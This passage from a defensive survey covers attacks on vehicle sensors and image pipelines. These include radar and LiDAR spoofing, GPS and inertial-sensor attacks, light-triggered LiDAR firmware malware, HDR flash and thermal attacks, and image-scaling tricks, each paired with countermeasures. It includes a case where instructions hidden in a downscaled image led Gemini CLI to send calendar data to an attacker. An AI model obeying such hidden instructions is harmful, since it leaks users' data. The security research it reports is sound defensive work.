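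A radar loses measurements when it stays silent. If it has 20 slots per second and randomly leaves 10% of them silent, it takes 1.5 seconds on average to accumulate three silent slots, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 20 metres. Doubling the silent share halves that time but also doubles the loss of data.

Other cars' radars can cause false alarms. If ordinary interference appears in 1% of the slots when the radar is silent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 silent slots is about 40%. Requiring interference in at least two of three silent slots before raising an alarm reduces the chance of a false alarm in each group of three to about 0.03%. However, an attacker who transmits 90% of the time then has a 2.8% chance of evading detection in each group, up from 0.1% when interference in one slot is enough to raise an alarm.

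An attacker who monitors the radar can make detection harder by stopping transmission when the radar stops. If the attacker's device is at distance D and takes τ seconds to react, its signal keeps reaching the radar until 2D/c + τ after the radar stops. Real echoes from the maximum range R keep arriving until 2R/c, so the radar detects an unexplained signal only if τ is greater than 2(R − D)/c. For a maximum range of 250 metres and an attacker 50 metres away, that is 1.3 microseconds, so the test may miss equipment that reacts faster.

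### Mirrors and metasurfaces

A passive reflector emits no signal, so in the formula above p is zero and the chance of escape is 1, however many silent slots the radar adds. The reflected signal also has the correct random timing, slope or fingerprint, because the sensor produced it.

An ordinary mirror can deceive a LiDAR. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) presents mirrors as a low-cost alternative to laser equipment. A mirror redirects the beam to another object, and the LiDAR places that object straight ahead, behind the mirror. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), a moving mirror disturbed the position estimates of a system with a modern, protected LiDAR. However, the mirror had to be close, as the number of false points dwindled once the nearest distance exceeded three metres. Wind also makes a motorised mirror hard to operate outdoors for long.

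Brightness may reveal that a LiDAR is detecting a reflection in a mirror. In the real recordings for *MirrorGuard* (2026), phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as the background at the same range, and a white car seen in the mirror looked no brighter to the LiDAR. *MirrorGuard* also tested its brightness check against an attacker with full knowledge of it. With phantoms made about twice as bright, the check still confirmed the phantom as early as before in all 18 simulated drives, and its recall (the share of true cases it catches) was 82% in simulation and 89% on the recordings. *MirrorGuard* brightened the phantoms in software, so these figures do not show whether an attacker could do the same with a real mirror.

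A metasurface is a more versatile radio reflector. It is a flat panel of many small elements, each of which can switch between two ways of reflecting a wave. Earlier attacks with metasurfaces imitated a single feature, such as the frequency shift caused by motion, and left the rest of the signal implausible. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) recorded a real event, such as a person moving, and trained a neural network to find panel settings that reproduce the whole recording. In the most direct comparison with real activity, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings assigned 58% of the fakes to the intended activity, compared with 20% expected by chance.

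In that test, the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver and used an eavesdropping antenna to estimate the receiver's measurements. Other tests used feedback that Wi-Fi devices send unencrypted. Encrypting this feedback would stop attackers from reading it, but they could still use an eavesdropping antenna. A perfect fake would pass every later check that uses only the same sensor's data, because the measurement would match one from a real event.

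Kortz and colleagues tested Wi-Fi sensing indoors, where the transmitter, receiver and panel all stayed still. A car's radar moves, so the attacker would have to predict how the signal changes as the car approaches. The experiments therefore show that silence and random signals cannot rule out a passive fake, but not that a roadside panel could place a convincing car in front of a moving vehicle. The attack became harder when it had to match more measurements at once, which is a reason to give radars more antennas and bandwidth.

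### Satellite receivers and inertial units

Real positioning satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its false satellite signals from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect the difference. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 centimetres for the most common GPS signal, a wave at angle θ to the line between them reaches them with a phase difference of 180° × cos θ. Satellites at 0°, 60° and 90° give differences of 180°, 90° and 0°. Signals from one spoofer all give the same value, whichever satellites they imitate.

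The check requires a second antenna, careful calibration and space, which a small drone may not have. Reflections from buildings disturb the phase, so the receiver should wait for several consistent readings before it raises an alarm. An attacker with transmitters in several places can imitate the different directions, though coordinating them is much harder than using one. The check also can't restore a position when a jammer drowns out the satellite signals.

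Receivers can look for other signs of spoofing with little or no extra hardware. Satellite signals arrive weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so a crude spoofer causes a noticeable jump in power. A sudden jump in the receiver's clock is equally suspicious. A patient attacker can avoid both jumps by matching the genuine signals first and then pulling the position away gradually.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) detects spoofed LiDAR positioning with an inertial unit, which receives no outside signal. But most vehicle units are MEMS devices, chips with microscopic moving parts that vibrate strongly at certain frequencies. Xiao and colleagues describe how sound near such a resonant frequency produces a false signal. The unit's electronics may then make this fast vibration look like slow movement. If software reads the sensor 1,000 times a second, a vibration at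 1,010 Hz looks the same as one at 10 Hz, and a drone's autopilot may try to correct a wobble that does not exist.

Padding and a sealed housing weaken the sound before it reaches the chip, but they add weight and trap heat. A reduction of 20 decibels cuts sound pressure to a tenth, so an attacker with the same loudspeaker would have to come ten times closer. A filter ahead of the digital converter reduces fast vibrations but cannot remove them completely. Reading the sensor at slightly irregular intervals turns the false slow movement into noise, for much the same reason that random timing scatters LiDAR phantoms.

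A vehicle can also carry two inertial units with different resonant frequencies. A single tone will then disturb one far more than the other, and the disagreement between their readings reveals a problem. With two units, software may be unable to tell which one is wrong, whereas three allow a majority vote. Identical units offer much less protection because the same sound can disturb all of them, causing a common-cause failure. An attacker with several loudspeakers could still try to match each unit's resonance.

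### Filters, shielding and tamper checks

Camera chips respond to near-infrared light that people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) used this to project invisible patterns onto objects with an infrared flashlight and a transparent film. An infrared-blocking filter in front of the chip removes most of this light. Such a filter is cheap and works for daytime cameras, but many surveillance cameras need infrared light at night. The filter also has to let visible light through, so it does not stop attacks that use a projector, a bright lamp or a printed adversarial patch. Attacks on exposure and image processing need defences in the next stage of the pipeline.

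A metal housing and shielded cables keep much radio interference away from a sensor's circuits, though they add weight and make cooling harder. A camera or LiDAR also needs an opening for light, which leaves a gap in the shielding. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate interference can disturb the receiving circuit, beam-steering parts and internal monitoring sensors of LiDARs even after strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. Such tests check whether a device works under expected levels of interference, not how it responds when an attacker searches for its most sensitive frequency. Interference with the monitoring sensors is a particular concern because a LiDAR uses them to detect its own faults.

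Some attackers can touch the sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker sticks a specific kind of tape over a camera or LiDAR. Both sensors are usually within reach on a parked car, and few owners inspect them before driving.

If a film over a sensor bent the incoming light by 1°, an object 40 metres away would appear 70 centimetres to one side. The perception system can check for this by comparing the positions of fixed parts of the car body in the camera image with those recorded at calibration. The same check works for a LiDAR if part of the vehicle is in its field of view. Dirt or a replaced windscreen may cause false alarms, and the check may miss a film that covers only part of the lens and leaves the reference points unaffected. For a robotaxi fleet,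 inspecting and cleaning the sensors between trips is a sensible addition.

### What a signature on sensor data proves

A digital signature protects data after measurement. The sensor uses a secret key to compute a short code from each frame, a timestamp and a running number. The receiving computer checks the code with a matching public key. If an attacker on the cable changes even one pixel, the check fails. The running number exposes replayed frames, which would otherwise pass the check. Signing would stop the attack mentioned earlier, in which someone inserts manipulated images into the link between a camera and its processor. For this, the vehicle needs extra computation for every frame and a secure way to store and replace keys.

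The signature covers S(w), the sensor's output for the scene w. It shows that this output reached the computer unchanged, but not that it describes w accurately. A camera will produce a valid signature for an image of a doctored road sign, and a LiDAR will do the same for a phantom object created by a laser or a mirror, because the deception happens before the sensor produces its data.

Satellite positioning has the same limit. Europe's Galileo system signs its navigation messages so that an attacker cannot forge new ones. But an attacker can still record the real signals and rebroadcast them with different delays. The messages still pass the signature check, and each extra microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the measured distance from a satellite.

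A signature is also only as trustworthy as the device that creates it. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) places LiDAR in a vehicle's trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the rest of the system to be secure. In its tests, attacks on cameras alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, while a compromised LiDAR was much more serious.

### Malware inside a LiDAR

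Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, tested how malware already inserted in a LiDAR's firmware could affect a real vehicle. They installed the malware in an Ouster OS1-128 in a closed test environment, with help from the manufacturer's engineers. They did not find a weakness in Ouster's products or supply chain.

The malware did nothing until the LiDAR received a brief coded light signal. It could then add false points or delete real ones before the LiDAR sent its data. The signal worked outdoors from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres), from the roadside as a car passed at 35 miles per hour, and indoors by reflection from walls and ceilings. Unlike laser spoofing, the attack did not require careful aiming or a continuous beam. Ambient light outdoors occasionally triggered the malware.

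The researchers then tested the attack on a tactical autonomous vehicle running its normal driving software, sending the signal from about 100 feet away. In one run, the LiDAR stopped sending data and the vehicle made an emergency stop, as it would after an ordinary fault. In another, false people appeared in the vehicle's path, and it swerved to avoid them and eventually abandoned its mission. In the last run, the malware deleted a traffic barrel from the data, and the vehicle drove into the barrel.

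Combining sensors did not prevent the failures, even though the vehicle's cameras worked normally throughout. The researchers suspect that its software gives the LiDAR more weight when judging nearby obstacles, but they could not inspect the fusion process. They ran each vehicle test only once. The results show that these failures can happen on this vehicle, but not how often they would occur or whether another fusion design would prevent them.

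None of the LiDAR protections described earlier would help against this malware. Random pulses and fingerprints may reject every false echo, but the malware changes the points afterwards. If the LiDAR then signs its output, the false points receive a valid signature. Simple statistical checks would also be of little use, because the malware can choose the properties of each point. The point density of one false person was within 5% of that of real people nearby.

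Signing firmware protects sensors only partially. Hallyburton and Pajic note that a vehicle's main computer usually verifies its software at start-up, but its sensors may not. If a supplier's development system is compromised, malicious code can enter the firmware before it is signed, and the signature will still be valid. The signature also often does not cover calibration tables and settings, which affect the sensor's output. A single infected version could reach every vehicle in a fleet, and one light signal might activate the malicious code in several vehicles at once.

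They therefore want protection to start with the supply chain, including secure start-up inside the sensor, checks on suppliers, purchases from more than one source and independent audits of firmware. They put runtime attestation next, in which the sensor regularly proves to another computer that it is running approved code. This would detect code changed after approval, but the exchange adds delay and another component that can fail. They rank comparisons with other sensors last, as a secondary safeguard. They did not test any of these measures against their malware.

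Attestation, like a firmware signature, cannot detect malicious code that was already in the version the manufacturer approved, because the sensor will correctly report that it is running approved code. Finding that code requires someone independent of the supplier to examine the firmware, which carmakers rarely do today.

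## Protecting image formation and preprocessing

A valid signature shows that a camera's data arrived unchanged, but the picture a model receives has gone through many processing steps. The camera fills in colours (demosaicing) and adjusts tone (tone mapping), and it may also merge several exposures into one frame and shift the picture to cancel out shaking. Other software may then compress the image and shrink it to the size the model expects.

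Each step in forming and preprocessing an image works only under certain conditions. Merging exposures requires steady light, stabilization requires accurate motion sensor readings, and shrinking an image is safe only if the dropped pixels resemble the ones that remain. An attacker who breaks one of these conditions can spoil the image before it reaches the model, or add content that a person looking at the original would not notice.

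### Pulsed light against HDR cameras

A single exposure cannot capture both a sunlit road and the inside of a tunnel. Many cameras therefore use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. One commercial design uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. Shorter exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and longer ones preserve it in dark areas.

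In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light to make these exposures inconsistent with each other, an attack they call FLASH. A pulse may fall within one exposure and miss another, and it is most likely to fall within the longest. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera, but no access to it and no knowledge of its exact timing.

A common way to merge exposures is to divide each reading Iⱼ by its exposure time Δtⱼ and take a weighted average:

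Ê = Σ wⱼ(Iⱼ/Δtⱼ) / Σ wⱼ.

If a flash adds brightness F to exposure k, the estimate Ê rises by F × wₖ/Σwⱼ. With three equally weighted exposures, a flash three times as bright as the scene doubles the estimate even if it reaches only one exposure. Tone mapping may then darken the whole picture to compensate. If the flash saturates that exposure, the software may discard it and rely on the shorter ones, which are too dark to show unlit objects.

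The researchers tested seven cameras in a dimly lit room with the light two metres away. They compared the attack with steady light of the same measured brightness and with randomly timed flashes.

| Camera | Frames at least 80% darker than under steady light | Frames at least 80% darker than under random flashes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Some frames go dark |
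| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Some frames go dark |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Picture brightens |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Picture brightens or darkens slightly |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Objects lose contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

These comparisons exaggerate the darkening. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 68.2 under steady light, 11.2 with no added light and 9.0 during the attack. The attacked picture was slightly darker than the dim room, even though a bright light was shining at the camera. The camera's reaction is clearer evidence, because it turned on its spotlight or infrared mode, as it does in poor visibility, in all ten attack trials and in none of the 20 trials with other light. But HDR merging may not explain all the darkening,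 because the camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% to 30% of frames.

Daylight and distance weaken the attack. In simulated daylight, it changed the image's brightness by less than about 8%, even at the closest settings. At night, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a dashboard device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the light three metres in front of the camera. Without the attack, the display showed a green path on a clear road and a red, blocked path when an object stood ahead, but during the attack it showed neither. In the recorded video, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, while glare and a dark band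 hid parts of the road.

Domeke and colleagues could not see OpenPilot's internal state, so the missing path might mean that the software had lost the object or that it had detected a problem with the image. The car never moved, so the test also does not show a driving failure.

### Rejecting bad exposures before merging

Domeke and colleagues propose a defence that checks each exposure before the camera merges it with the others. It compares the exposure's brightness with that of recent or known clean exposures, discards the exposure if the difference is too large, and builds the picture from the rest. In simulated night scenes with three exposures per frame, it caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

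The simulation favoured the defence because the attack affected only the long exposure. If pulses corrupted two exposures out of three, discarding one would not be enough. Oncoming headlights or the end of a tunnel could also change the light abruptly and cause false rejections. The prototype takes about 109 milliseconds per frame, while a camera running at 30 frames per second allows only 33. Optimised firmware should be faster, but commercial cameras do not give access to the separate exposures, so only manufacturers can add the check to a real ISP.

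Manufacturers could also randomise the timing of the exposures, for the same reason that LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses. The researchers suggest this but did not test it. Some newer sensors avoid the problem by measuring bright and dark areas at the same time, which leaves no gap between exposures to exploit.

### Images that change when they shrink

Many models accept only small images, so software shrinks larger ones first. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described how to exploit this with an image that shows one thing at full size and another after shrinking. The attack works, according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), because scaling algorithms do not process all pixels equally. The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps only one pixel from each block.

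Suppose the software shrinks this 6 × 6 image to 2 × 2 by keeping the centre of each 3 × 3 block:

```
□ □ □ □ □ □
□ ■ □ □ ■ □
□ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □
□ ■ □ □ ■ □
□ □ □ □ □ □
```

An attacker changes 4 of the 36 pixels in a white square, so a person sees four dots on white, but the model receives a solid black square after the image is shrunk. In larger images, the attacker can change a much smaller share of the pixels, since shrinking a picture from 2,240 to 224 pixels per side keeps only one pixel in a hundred. Bicubic scaling blends 16 pixels into one, but at this size it still ignores 84 of every hundred unless the software smooths the image first.

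Area averaging removes this weakness by setting each new pixel to the mean of its whole block. In the example, each block contains eight white pixels and one black one, so the result is a light grey square. To make the square black, the attacker would have to blacken every pixel of the original, which anyone looking at it would notice. Developers should check which algorithm their software uses, because *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) found that the default settings of some common machine-learning tools were vulnerable.

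*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) explains that, in a scaling attack, the full-size image has to resemble a harmless picture while the shrunken one has to resemble the attacker's target. Software can therefore compare the two versions and raise an alarm if their content differs.

Older image-scaling attacks mostly targeted image classifiers. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used the technique to hide written instructions from users of AI assistants. In one demonstration, a user uploaded a seemingly harmless picture to Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Google's models. Shrinking the picture made the hidden instructions readable to the model, which then sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool did not ask for confirmation because its settings approved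 such actions automatically. Similar images worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products.

Trail of Bits had to work out which scaling algorithm each product used, but this is a weak barrier because test images reveal the algorithm. Varying the scale may not help much either. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports that hidden instructions optimised by an adaptive method succeeded in 84.5% of attempts across different scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for fixed instructions.

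Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact image the model will receive, and requiring confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. It advises against relying on a supposedly safer scaling algorithm. These measures are easy to adopt for a chatbot, but a car or drone has no user to check each frame, and its processor may not be able to handle full-size images. For these systems, shrinking images by area averaging is more practical, and developers should record and test the shrunken image because the camera's original may look harmless. The best place for an automatic detector depends on the rest of the pipeline.

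### Attacks tuned to one camera

Two cameras can take different pictures of the same scene because their image signal processors (ISPs) sharpen, denoise and adjust colours differently. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, by Phan, Mannan and Heide, describes attacks that use these differences to make a classifier mislabel images from one camera but not from others feeding the same classifier. Altering the raw image caused misclassification on a chosen ISP 92% of the time. Altering the scene in front of the camera caused misclassification with a particular lens 90% of the time.

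Manufacturers keep the workings of their ISPs secret, but this secrecy gave little protection. The researchers recorded each ISP's inputs and outputs and trained a neural network to imitate it. An imitation whose output looked right was often not accurate enough, so they refined it on altered versions of the images they wanted to attack. An attacker would need similar access to a camera of the same type.

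A test on one camera is therefore weak evidence about another, and a new ISP or firmware update is a reason to repeat the test. Differences between ISPs could also help the defender. If a vehicle has two cameras with different ISPs and overlapping views, a pattern that works on only one of them would make their results disagree. An attacker trying to fool both would need one pattern that satisfies two sets of conditions.

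Attackers can use image stabilization to activate an adversarial patch. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes patches that work only when the picture blurs in a particular way. The attacker uses sound to disturb the camera's motion sensors, and the stabilizer creates the blur by correcting for shaking that isn't there. The patch doesn't affect cars not targeted with the sound, so an inspection vehicle looking for dangerous patterns would probably miss it.

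On closed roads, the researchers measured the attack's success rate over its best 150 consecutive frames. When they knew the detector, they hid a stop sign in all of these frames and created a false one in 86.4%. When they transferred the patches to other detectors, they hid the sign in 98.3% of frames and created a false one in 64.2%. Blur without a patch hid the sign in 3.3% of frames, which shows that combining the two matters.

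The roadside equipment could hide the sign throughout the best 50 frames at distances of up to six metres, but it was less effective farther away. Picking the best stretch of frames makes the attack look more reliable than an average over the whole approach would. The attack was tested only at speeds of up to 15 km/h. The vehicle's cameras were smartphones, so the results may not apply to automotive cameras with different stabilization or none.

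Acoustic shielding of the motion sensors, discussed with the other sensor protections, addresses the cause. Zhu and colleagues also suggest comparing each frame's quality with that of the previous one and giving less weight to detections in a suddenly blurred frame. This could make the system less confident that the road is clear, though it would not restore a hidden sign. Compression and smoothing also weakened the patches, but only at strengths that noticeably impaired normal detection.

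### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect people by their heat, which makes them useful at night and in fog. Their raw data have far more brightness levels than the models use, so software has to compress the range, a step called equalization. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) found weaknesses in equalization, calibration and the lens.

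Equalization normally boosts faint differences, but in scenes with widely varying temperatures it can turn into simple linear scaling. The researchers found that this formula fitted one of their cameras:

I′ = 0.83 × 255 × (I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min).

Suppose the raw values in a scene range from 6,000 to 7,500 and a pedestrian has a value of 7,250. The pedestrian's brightness in the final image is then about 176 out of 255. If a hot object anywhere in the picture raises the maximum to 16,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to about 26, although the pedestrian is as warm as before.

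In road tests at 40 km/h, a heat source beside the road made all three detectors miss a pedestrian in every image from one camera. With a second camera, they missed the pedestrian in at least 93% of images. With the third, which uses a different, proprietary equalization method, they missed the pedestrian in 43% to 78% of images.

The defence finds the sharp spike that a heat source causes in the distribution of brightness values and excludes it from the calculation. With this defence, one detector found the pedestrian in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and all images at 10 and 5 metres. Images with natural heat sources such as sunlight changed little.

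The effect of the calibration attack can last for minutes after the heat source is gone. Every few minutes, the camera estimates a correction for each pixel to compensate for its own warming. If a hot object stays in view during this estimate, the camera keeps subtracting too much at that spot after the object has gone. A shaped heat source can leave a dark figure that detectors misclassify as a pedestrian. At 40 km/h, the attack worked in at least 55% to 92% of images, depending on the camera. But to prepare it, the researchers had to hold the source within three metres of the camera for several seconds or longer.

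To prevent this, Bhupathiraju and colleagues count the frames over which each pixel's correction keeps rising and pause the correction when the count reaches a set limit. The method removed the false figure in their test. When a real pedestrian stood in front of the camera for five minutes, it paused the correction for only 3.6 seconds in total. But any drop in the correction resets the count, so an attacker who knows the rule might avoid the pause by varying the heat.

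Reflections inside the lens can create a ghost image directly opposite a hot object. If the object is at (x_s, y_s) and the optical centre at (x₀, y₀), the ghost appears at (2x₀ − x_s, 2y₀ − y_s). Software can calculate this position and darken it, which removed every ghost in the tests. People are not hot enough to trigger this correction, but the correction might also erase a pedestrian who appears opposite a hot exhaust pipe in the image.

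### Correcting LiDAR scans for motion

Preprocessing can also distort data that a LiDAR measured correctly. A rotating LiDAR typically takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres. Software uses an estimate of the car's motion to adjust the points as if they had all been measured at the same moment. If this estimate depends on satellite positioning, an attacker can distort the point cloud by sending false satellite signals, without interfering with the LiDAR.

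An error of 2 metres per second in the car's speed displaces points from the start of the scan by 20 centimetres relative to those from the end. An error of 5° per second in its rotation shifts an object 40 metres away by up to 35 centimetres. Such errors can blur outlines or break up an object, particularly where the beginning and end of the scan meet.

Inertial and wheel sensors drift very little over a tenth of a second, so the software can use them for this correction and reserve satellite data for the long-term position. It can also reject impossible changes in velocity. A jump of 2 metres per second between two scans would require an acceleration of about twice gravity, more than ordinary tyres can produce. A patient attacker could stay below this limit. An error of 0.2 metres per second distorts the scan by only 2 centimetres, but the false position itself may still be dangerous.

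### Filtering the image before the model

Developers can also add a preprocessing step to remove adversarial patterns. Compression, smoothing and bit-depth reduction (using fewer brightness levels) all discard fine detail, which includes many of these patterns. They require no retraining and run quickly. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, found that three common filters each took less than a millisecond per image, compared with about 400 milliseconds for a small neural network on the same computer.

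A more elaborate filter sends the image back through the camera's processing. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide trained a neural network to estimate the raw sensor readings behind a finished image. A learned image signal processor and a conventional one each turn those readings into a new image, and the method blends the two. This tends to remove patterns that an attacker added to the finished image, because they do not resemble anything a sensor would record.

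In one test, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A standard classifier then identified 66% of the attacked images correctly after the RAW treatment, 50% after the best competing filter and 22% after JPEG compression. An attack designed to get around input filters reduced accuracy to 39% with a version of the RAW method modified slightly for this test, and to between 0% and 6% with the others. Training on artificial raw data instead of real camera recordings reduced accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. The main comparisons cover only attacked images, so they do not measure any loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. The method probably helps less against a printed patch, because a real sensor records the patch like anything else in the scene.

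Simple filters can work well against attackers who do not expect them. *MissClick* (2026) tested attacks on models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. On one model, JPEG compression or blur cut the rate of induced wrong clicks from 75% to below 21%. Compression also reduced that model's normal accuracy from 84.2% to 79.3%, but it reduced another model's by less than one percentage point.

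Attackers who know about the filter can include it in their optimisation. *DRIFT* (2026) tested adversarial patches on models that control robots. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success at derailing tasks to 2%, but the success rate rose to 28.7% when the attacker accounted for compression, still much lower than without the filter. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the results of a robot's actions, reports that JPEG compression and median filtering lost more of their benefit against such attackers than random noise did, because their effects are predictable. For the same reason, an attacker could try to design a pattern that becomes harmful only after compression, much as a scaling attack takes effect only after the image is shrunk. Developers should therefore test a filter on patterns optimised with it in place.

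The benefit also depends on the model that receives the filtered image. Mukta and colleagues compared ResNet50, a fairly large network, with two small ones designed for phones and cameras. They took 500 images that all three classified correctly and altered them very slightly with a simple one-step attack. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each filter reversed, and how many unaltered images EfficientNetB0 still classified correctly after filtering.

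| Filter | ResNet50: attacks reversed | MobileNetV2: attacks reversed | EfficientNetB0: attacks reversed | EfficientNetB0: accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction to 4 bits | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% | 57.0% |
| Blur and JPEG combined | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% |
| Strong blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 63.2% |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 pixels | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
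| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 80.4% |
| Halving the size and enlarging again | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 73.4% |

On EfficientNetB0, every filter in the table did far more harm than good. Bit-depth reduction reversed almost no attacks and caused errors on 43% of unaltered images, all of which the model had classified correctly without the filter. MobileNetV2 did somewhat better, but its recovery rate fell below 9% for every filter when the attacks were slightly stronger.

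Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to the way small networks process colour and feature channels separately. This explanation is plausible, but testing three networks against one type of attack is not enough to establish it. The EfficientNetB0 results call for particular caution because they hardly changed with the strength of the attack. The network's internal scaling also made the team's image-quality measurements unusable, so a quirk of the set-up may have contributed to the results. The MobileNetV2 results are probably the better guide to what filters can do on small devices.

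The researchers propose using the filters as an alarm instead, flagging an image if filtering changes the model's output. In their results for EfficientNetB0, filtering changed the answer for about a quarter of unaltered images on average, but almost never restored the correct answer for attacked images. The alarm would therefore go off mainly for unaltered images, unless filtering often switches attacked images from one wrong answer to another.

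## Making models resist transferred attacks

Filters remove only some adversarial patterns, so the model must withstand the rest. A transferred attack works only if the surrogate and the target make the same mistake, which they often do because models trained on similar data learn similar features. Even algorithms that work in completely different ways may depend on the same physics or geometry. The right defence depends on the cause of the shared mistake, since retraining can change a model's features but not the geometry of two cameras.

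### Models that learn similar features

Attacks transfer more strongly between models that share features, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose model A multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The attacker then applies the same changes to the input of model B, which has weights of the same size but with signs the attacker does not know. If the signs match model A's for only half the pixels, the changes cancel out. If they match for 75%, 7,500 changes lower B's score and 2,500 raise it, so the score falls by 1, half as much as in model A.

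Attackers can improve their odds by optimising one pattern against several surrogates and many viewing conditions at once. They look for the pattern δ that maximises

Σₖ wₖ Eₜ[L(fₖ(t(x, δ)), y)].

Here x is the scene, y the correct answer, fₖ one of the surrogates and wₖ the weight the attacker gives it. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The transformation t is a random change in viewing angle, distance or lighting, and Eₜ is the average over such changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a single-model version, designed to keep a sticker on a road sign effective as conditions change. Developers can use the same objective to produce patterns for training and testing. A high average doesn't guarantee transfer, though, because a pattern that works on four out of five surrogates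 may still fail on the target.

Bird's-eye-view (BEV) models illustrate how widely an attack on shared features can transfer. These models combine images from several cameras into a map of learned features, as if seen from above. Other networks use the map to detect objects or mark the areas that vehicles occupy. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a car wrap that disrupts the map's features around the car. They optimised it on one model, BEVFormer-base, in a driving simulator and tested it on seven others. For comparison, they made a second wrap that targets the detector's final scores. The table shows results for six of the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means better perception.

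| Model and task | Ordinary paint | Wrap targeting final scores | Wrap targeting map features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base, detection (surrogate) | 0.618 | 0.564 | 0.191 |
| BEVFormer-small, detection | 0.721 | 0.683 | 0.285 |
| BEVFormer-tiny, detection | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.381 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot, marking vehicle areas | 0.509 | 0.450 | 0.253 |
| Cross View Transformer, marking vehicle areas | 0.609 | 0.505 | 0.307 |
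| SinBEVT, marking vehicle areas | 0.570 | 0.467 | 0.273 |

The best evidence for shared features comes from the models that mark vehicle areas, because their task and designs differ from the surrogate's. The detectors in the simulation all belong to the BEVFormer family, so transfer among them is less surprising. All the models also had brief extra training on the same 500 simulated scenes, which may have made them more alike. But the wrap also worked without that training, reducing the Cross View Transformer's score from 0.234 to 0.065.

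The researchers then printed the wrap, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with six cameras. BEVFormer-base missed the wrapped car in 49.6% of the cases where it had detected the car in ordinary paint. Two versions of BEVDet, which builds its map by another method, missed it in 64.4% and 42.1%. A badly placed box counted as a miss. A wrap from earlier research on single-camera detectors also caused misses in 29% to 43% of cases, and the study did not test an equally loud but random wrap, so unusual paint alone may account for some of the effect.

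### Stripes that mislead every stereo camera

A stereo camera measures depth by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. An object's position in the two pictures differs by d pixels, and its distance is

Z = fB/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the gap between the lenses. To find d, the software tries many shifts and picks the one with the lowest matching cost C. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns are a problem. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then at any pixel x

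C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for every whole number n, so several shifts fit almost equally well. Suppose fB is 84 and a striped board stands 7 metres away. The correct shift is 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels also fit, and they would place the board at 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated depth of real obstacles, without machine learning or a surrogate model. The patterns worked on two classical matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two popular commercial cameras. On one of those cameras, the ZED2, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The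 team also demonstrated the attack at up to 40 km/h, but only in simulation.

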